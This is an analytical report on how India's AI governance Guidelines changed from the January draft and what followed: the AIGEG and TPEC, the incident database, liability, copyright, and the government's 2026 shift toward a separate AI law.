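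The Guidelines keep voluntary measures as the starting point. The Drafting Committee argued that these measures can adapt as risks change and produce evidence for later rules, and that regulators might make some of them mandatory as the industry matures. It also added incentives, which the January proposals had largely lacked. Firms that adopt safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials with some legal immunity), government certification or endorsement, technical help and venture capital. Pressure would come from published transparency reports, from competitors and civil society groups that report violations, and from hearings where regulators or parliamentary bodies question firms. The committee suggested that MeitY publish a schedule for compliance within the next nine to twelve months.

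The final text goes further on redress than the January report, which had left the subject to a sub-group working on the Digital India Act. The Drafting Committee wanted every organisation that deploys AI to have a visible complaints system, available in several languages, that people can use without fear of retaliation. But it was inconsistent about whether this would be compulsory. Its recommendations on accountability include "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms", while its advice to industry lists them among practices that should guide firms. A company could ignore either version unless a rule under an existing Act made it binding.

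The Wire mainly complained that the committee had created no enforceable obligations, even for high-risk uses by the state, such as in welfare and policing. In December 2025 a government statement from the Press Information Bureau (2025) said the Guidelines did not allow "unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That overstates what a non-binding document can do. The committee wrote that high-risk applications in fields such as health or finance "may require additional safeguards", and left sector regulators to impose them.

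### The incident database

Dadhich and colleagues complained that a company could not tell from the January report what counted as an incident, how to report one or what would happen if it reported late or not at all. They asked for standard procedures, ideally with colour-coded levels of urgency, and warned that firms might have to report the same event to several regulators. The Internet Governance Project wanted MeitY to use existing incident databases and metrics from abroad. The Centre for Internet & Society objected that a database records harm after it has happened, and said India also needed risk assessments before deployment. It also wanted research institutions and civil society organisations to have access to the database.

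The Drafting Committee kept the database but changed its structure. Sector regulators or other authorised bodies could run local databases in a common format, and a national system would query them. This could reduce duplicate reporting if the regulators agree on one form. The committee invited reports from individuals as well as organisations, but did not promise outside researchers access to the data. It dropped the January report's initial focus on public bodies and encouraged all organisations to report, without threatening penalties.

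The Guidelines also define an incident in two ways. In the main text, the committee quoted the OECD's definition, under which an AI system must lead to a specific harm. The glossary includes any malfunction or unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If a hospital's software recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, that is an incident under the glossary's definition but not the OECD's. A database meant for prevention should collect such near misses.

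### Classifying risk

Dadhich and colleagues wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. They argued that uniform rules would be too lenient for biometric surveillance or too strict for chatbots and recommendation engines. They also wanted consumer applications, which process a lot of personal data, to be treated separately from applications that businesses sell to each other, where contracts could settle most questions of liability.

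The Subcommittee had rejected classification by computing power or data alone, because risk also depends on where a system is used. It suggested examining a baseline framework for the whole AI ecosystem. The Drafting Committee listed six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. These categories describe kinds of harm and do not rank systems by how dangerous they are, so a biased hiring tool and a biased film recommender fall into the same category.

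The committee left the ranking to a future "India-specific" framework, which would use evidence of actual harm and consider vulnerable groups such as children and women. In its rough outline, low-risk applications might need only transparency reports and a complaints system, while high-risk ones would need more. It did not take up the distinction between consumer and business applications. The evidence was supposed to come largely from the incident database, which the committee scheduled for the medium term, so the framework would have to start with little evidence.

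The committee was more specific about loss of control. It recommended human review at critical decision points, and automatic safeguards such as circuit breakers in settings like high-speed trading, where people are too slow to intervene.

### Liability and tracing

The Internet Governance Project argued for less state involvement. It said private contracts should settle many questions of liability, since the buyers and sellers of AI products can negotiate who bears which risk. For applications that could do serious damage, it preferred the existing rules of the field. For example, regulators could review diagnostic software as they do prescription drugs, and navigation software under aviation rules. Contracts work best between companies with lawyers, whereas a patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis has usually negotiated nothing with the software's developer.

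The Drafting Committee chose graded liability, under which an organisation's responsibility would depend on what it does in the AI value chain, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. In a cloned-voice fraud, for example, the maker of the cloning app would face more liability if it had ignored obvious misuse than if it had checked its users and responded to complaints. The committee gave no formula for weighing the three factors. It also noted the Reserve Bank committee's call to tolerate first-time or one-off errors in finance, but left enforcement strategy to each regulator.

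The January report proposed tracing liability through digital identities, modelled on MeitY's "consent artefacts". Dadhich and colleagues objected that MeitY had not designed these artefacts to identify everyone in the chain, and they feared that forcing the idea into a new setting could harm data privacy and security. The Guidelines do not repeat the proposal. They discuss watermarks and identifiers attached to content, and the committee acknowledged that malicious users can bypass such tools and that tracing can threaten citizens' privacy.

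The committee still generally favoured the techno-legal approach. Its main example was a system that uses digital consent tokens to control which personal data goes into training a model. It admitted that the privacy technology can reduce a model's performance and does little about harm after training.

The Centre for Internet & Society had warned that digital systems leave some people out. It cited a land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant ledger) and weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The Drafting Committee presented India's digital identity and payment systems mainly as a means of inclusion and did not discuss such cases.

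### Copyright and personal data

The Subcommittee had mostly asked questions about copyright, but the Drafting Committee suggested an exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large collections of works. It asked the government's separate copyright committee to consider a version that would also protect copyright holders, and cited such exceptions in the European Union, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

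Dadhich and colleagues had proposed either an exception that copyright holders could opt out of or a licensing system under which AI companies would pay them reasonable fees. The Centre for Internet & Society had also supported suitable exceptions if India wanted to build its own foundation models. The committee's suggestion is closer to an exception than to compulsory payment, but the committee did not say whether authors could opt out or what protection they would get.

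Sridhar called the January report's failure to cover the use of personal data to train models "a big miss". In the final text, the Drafting Committee asked how far the data protection Act exempts publicly available personal data, and whether a rule that limits data to the purpose it was collected for can work for modern AI. It passed these questions to the proposed AI Governance Group.

### No separate AI law "at this stage"

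The Drafting Committee concluded in the Guidelines that, given the risks it could see so far, India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws could address many of those risks if regulators enforced them promptly and consistently. The Subcommittee had also preferred enforcing existing laws before writing new ones, but the Committee stated the conclusion more firmly. The conclusion was also consistent with the Internet Governance Project's earlier argument that existing principles could cover most of the problems of a "mythical generality called 'AI'".

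An annexure to the Guidelines matches particular harms with statutes. For discrimination by recruitment software, it lists laws on disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against disadvantaged castes and tribes. The list does not solve the problem of proof the Subcommittee had raised.

The committee did find gaps in existing laws. It wanted Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act, whose definition of an intermediary covers even cyber cafes, to make clear how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. It also called for a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could use AI analysis of medical scans to find out the sex of a foetus. The Guidelines do not mention the Digital India Act, the subject of the Subcommittee's last recommendation, although the Centre for Internet & Society had asked the government to clarify its status.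 The action plan puts amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws in the long term, but gives no dates for either.

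## What became of the proposed institutions and the question of an AI law

The first item in the Drafting Committee's action plan was to set up the AI Governance Group (AIGG). Five months after the Guidelines came out, MeitY created a coordinating body with a different name, a different chair and no regulators among its members.

### From the PSA to the minister

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* named the PSA as chair of the AIGG, in a list of members that the Drafting Committee called "illustrative". NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reports that the PSA's office still expected the PSA to chair the group in January 2026, when it published the white paper *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. The office wanted the AIGG to end "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes" by bringing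 ministries, regulators and advisory bodies together.

On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) instead. The order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), makes the IT minister, Vaishnaw, the chair and his junior minister, Prasada, the vice-chair. The eight other members are the PSA, the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants of MeitY and of the departments for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology.

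MeitY gave no reason in the order for changing the chair. One advantage is that a cabinet minister can take a proposal to the cabinet and direct his own ministry to act, whereas the PSA can only advise. But Vaishnaw's ministry also runs the IndiaAI Mission, so the person coordinating the rules for AI is now also responsible for promoting it. The PSA's office had no such programme. The group exists only under a ministry order that Vaishnaw approved, so a later minister could presumably change or abolish it in the same way.

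The AIGEG has largely the same functions as the AIGG. MeitY copied six of the AIGEG's nine terms of reference almost word for word from the Guidelines. These six cover coordinating policy across ministries and regulators, holding firms to Indian law, overseeing national initiatives, promoting useful AI, studying risks and legal gaps, and setting India's strategy on AI governance.

### The economic remit

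The other three terms are new and mostly concern jobs. The AIGEG must work with industry on a roadmap for deploying AI over the next decade. The roadmap should assess which kinds of job AI will affect, where in the country the effects will concentrate, and how far AI will replace workers or help them do their work. The group must also study the effects on the labour market in advance and draw up transition plans that allow for informal work and for differences in skill and region.

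The AIGEG's last new task is to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on whether the data, skills and legal frameworks are ready and whether the labour market can adjust. Suppose a bank wants to replace its call centres with software. Even if the software works well and treats customers fairly, the AIGEG could put this use under "defer" if thousands of people in one city would lose their jobs with no retraining in place. The bank could still go ahead, because MeitY attached no legal consequences to the categories. The risk classification that the Drafting Committee had recommended would instead rank uses by the harm they might cause.

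According to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, the government was acting on both the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, its annual review of the economy. The Survey's chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, argues for "multiple sector-specific approaches under a single vision" because India is short of capital, computing capacity and energy. That helps explain why two economic officials now sit on a body that the Drafting Committee had designed without any.

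### The missing regulators

The Drafting Committee's list for the AIGG had included the telecoms and competition regulators, the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank and SEBI. None of them has a seat on the AIGEG. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Nadkarni called this a "notable gap" that had raised questions about how comprehensive the new arrangement was.

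IndiaAI responds that regulators keep their roles in their own domains. That should reassure a regulator worried about losing powers, but it does little for coordination, which was the reason for having a central body. If many banks buy the same credit-scoring model, the Reserve Bank is responsible for the lending, the Data Protection Board for the customers' data and the competition regulator for the supplier's market power. All three would have had seats on the AIGG. On the other hand, regulators that are meant to be independent might find it awkward to sit on a committee under a minister. The AIGEG could still consult them, but MeitY's order does not require it to.

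Meanwhile, the Reserve Bank has acted on its own. Nadkarni reported in July that it had given banks and other regulated firms until 30 June 2026 to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models that banks buy from outside suppliers. Under the Guidelines, sector regulators are expected to take such steps, but the Subcommittee had feared that separate efforts like these would leave gaps between sectors.

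A retired senior civil servant from Punjab criticised the AIGEG more harshly in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). He complained that the defence and education ministries were missing and that industry and academia had no permanent seats. His main objection was that the group cannot compel anyone, for example by making a reluctant ministry change its training programmes or by overturning a purchase that automates jobs away. He wanted a Supreme AI Council under the Prime Minister, with the AIGEG carrying out its decisions.

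He is right about the lack of power, but the AIGEG has the same weakness. The Subcommittee had advised against giving the coordinating committee a statutory basis at first, and the Drafting Committee did not propose one either. Because a minister chairs it, the AIGEG probably has more political weight than the AIGG would have had.

### Expert support

The Subcommittee had wanted a Technical Secretariat with staff to do the daily work. In a second order of 13 April, MeitY (2026) instead set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC). The ministry's secretary chairs it, and its members include Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. Three industry bodies also have seats: Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and MAIT, which represents hardware manufacturers.

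The TPEC's tasks are to brief the AIGEG, report on new AI capabilities, identify risks and regulatory gaps, follow developments abroad and advise on diplomacy. *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, a notice from NeGD, the government's e-governance agency, describes it as a "standing" body, so it should outlast any single report. But a panel of professors and industry representatives cannot do the week-by-week work planned for the Secretariat, which was supposed to map the country's AI systems and negotiate commitments with companies.

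The Drafting Committee had suggested that the TPEC include experts in law, public administration and national security as well as engineering. MeitY said in a statement in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) that the members came from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy. Nadkarni's account of the membership includes the three industry associations but no consumer or civil rights organisation. This supports the Centre for Internet & Society's earlier concern about industry influence.

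The AI Safety Institute would do much of the Secretariat's technical work. The Drafting Committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials, research AI's likely effects on jobs and competition, and send risk assessments to the two other bodies. The committee also recommended a "hub-and-spoke" model, with a dedicated secretariat for research and drafting. In the January white paper, the PSA's office went further and gave the institute the main responsibility for checking that AI systems in every sector are safe.

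The public evidence of the institute's work so far is mostly research. By late July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was supporting 13 projects on responsible AI, in areas such as reducing bias, detecting deepfakes and assessing risk, according to figures that Nadkarni collected from the government. These projects may produce useful tools, but they are some way from testing the systems that Indian banks and hospitals already use. The Drafting Committee had not proposed letting the institute demand access to a company's model, so such testing would depend on companies' cooperation or a regulator's help.

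### The incident database

The AI incident database was still a plan in January 2026. The PSA's office repeated in its white paper that the government would establish one, and mentioned the OECD's AI incident monitor as a model to adapt to Indian conditions. Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports. Adding researchers and civil society was useful because they have less reason than a company to keep quiet about a failure, although the right to submit reports would not by itself give them access to reports from others.

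The database has probably not been built. No official announcement or press report about the new institutions mentions that it has opened, and the AIGEG's terms of reference do not mention it. The Drafting Committee had not named an operator for the national system, and the Technical Secretariat that was supposed to run it is no longer even planned. The action plan scheduled only the groundwork for the short term, so the database may not be late, but the government is now considering a law without the evidence of harm that the Subcommittee had wanted to collect first.

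### The Advisory Group

The official accounts of the new bodies do not record whether the Advisory Group still meets, has merged into another body or has dissolved. An annexure to the Guidelines covers the group's history up to the Subcommittee's draft, and then covers the Drafting Committee. MeitY did not mention the Advisory Group in the order creating the AIGEG.

The group may have stopped work after the Subcommittee's report was published. Its purpose was to develop a framework, and other bodies have since taken over the drafting and coordination. Some of its members have joined the new bodies. Ravindran and Nasscom are on the TPEC, and Sood, the PSA, is on the AIGEG. Sood chaired the original group and was supposed to chair its successor, but he is an ordinary member of the AIGEG, which the IT minister leads.

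### How the government changed its mind about a law

At the start of 2026 the government still held to the Guidelines' position that India did not need a separate AI law, and the PSA's white paper did not propose one. *Why India’s Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* (Bansal, 2026) attributes this to the view that governance should work inside AI systems, through technical controls at each stage of their life, backed by existing laws. On 30 March the parliamentary committee on communications and IT presented a report examining AI's impact ministry by ministry (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026). Two weeks later, MeitY asked the AIGEG to study the need for "legal amendments", which would be a smaller step than a new Act.

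As recently as December 2025, the government had preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible. Vaishnaw changed that position on 11 June, when he told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specific to AI because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni thought this seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance, but pointed out that the new provisions might end up in the long-planned overhaul of that Act. On 9 July Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said that the government would consult different groups and begin drafting.

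Events in the courts that year gave some support to both positions. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. It found provisionally that the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's reports to train its models. The Subcommittee had read the Act's exceptions much more narrowly. If the court upholds this view after a full hearing, existing law permits AI developers more than the Subcommittee thought, which weakens one argument for new legislation.

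Judges also used existing law to order the removal of deepfakes. In April the Delhi High Court protected the actor Allu Arjun's name, image and voice from people exploiting them with AI. On 5 August the Bombay High Court told platforms to take down fake material about the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family, and asked why victims of clearly abusive content had to go to court at all. Unlike film stars and ministers, most victims of deepfakes cannot afford lawyers. The cases fit the Subcommittee's view that the law on deepfakes was adequate but was not acted on quickly enough.

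The government can deal with part of that problem without a new Act. In spring 2026 it proposed tightening the rules on AI-generated content again, by requiring labels on images and video to stay clearly visible throughout. Press organisations, including the Editors Guild of India, demanded that the government withdraw the draft amendments, and SFLC.in warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". Their objections would apply equally to an AI law that gave the government similar powers.

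The case for legislation is stronger on liability. During the summer session of Parliament, the opposition member Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots and other generative AI count as intermediaries and can therefore claim safe harbour. Prasada replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. The Drafting Committee had asked for an amendment to settle this question. Until Parliament passes one, neither a company that runs a chatbot in India nor anyone the chatbot harms can be sure whether the company is liable for the chatbot's output.

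### A late consultation paper

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes it as the intended foundation of a techno-legal framework. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as saying "I will request the department" to produce it, which suggests that the paper was at an early stage three months after Krishnan had talked about starting to draft.

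Vaishnaw wanted the paper to concentrate on safety and singled out deepfakes. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. This is close to the Guidelines' approach, so his law may be less strict than the word "law" suggests. He was firmer at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, where he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). By then the consultation was due "in the coming weeks".

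The paper did not appear that month. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in the most advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The explanation is believable, because in June a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank had already said that the government and regulators were occupied with models of the class of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. But AI developers will keep releasing stronger models, so the ministry would never publish if it waited for them to stop.

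Even if the paper had come out promptly, MeitY would still have had to consider the responses and draft a bill, and both houses of Parliament would have had to pass it. Companies might then have had a long time to comply. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, for example, takes full effect only on 13 May 2027.
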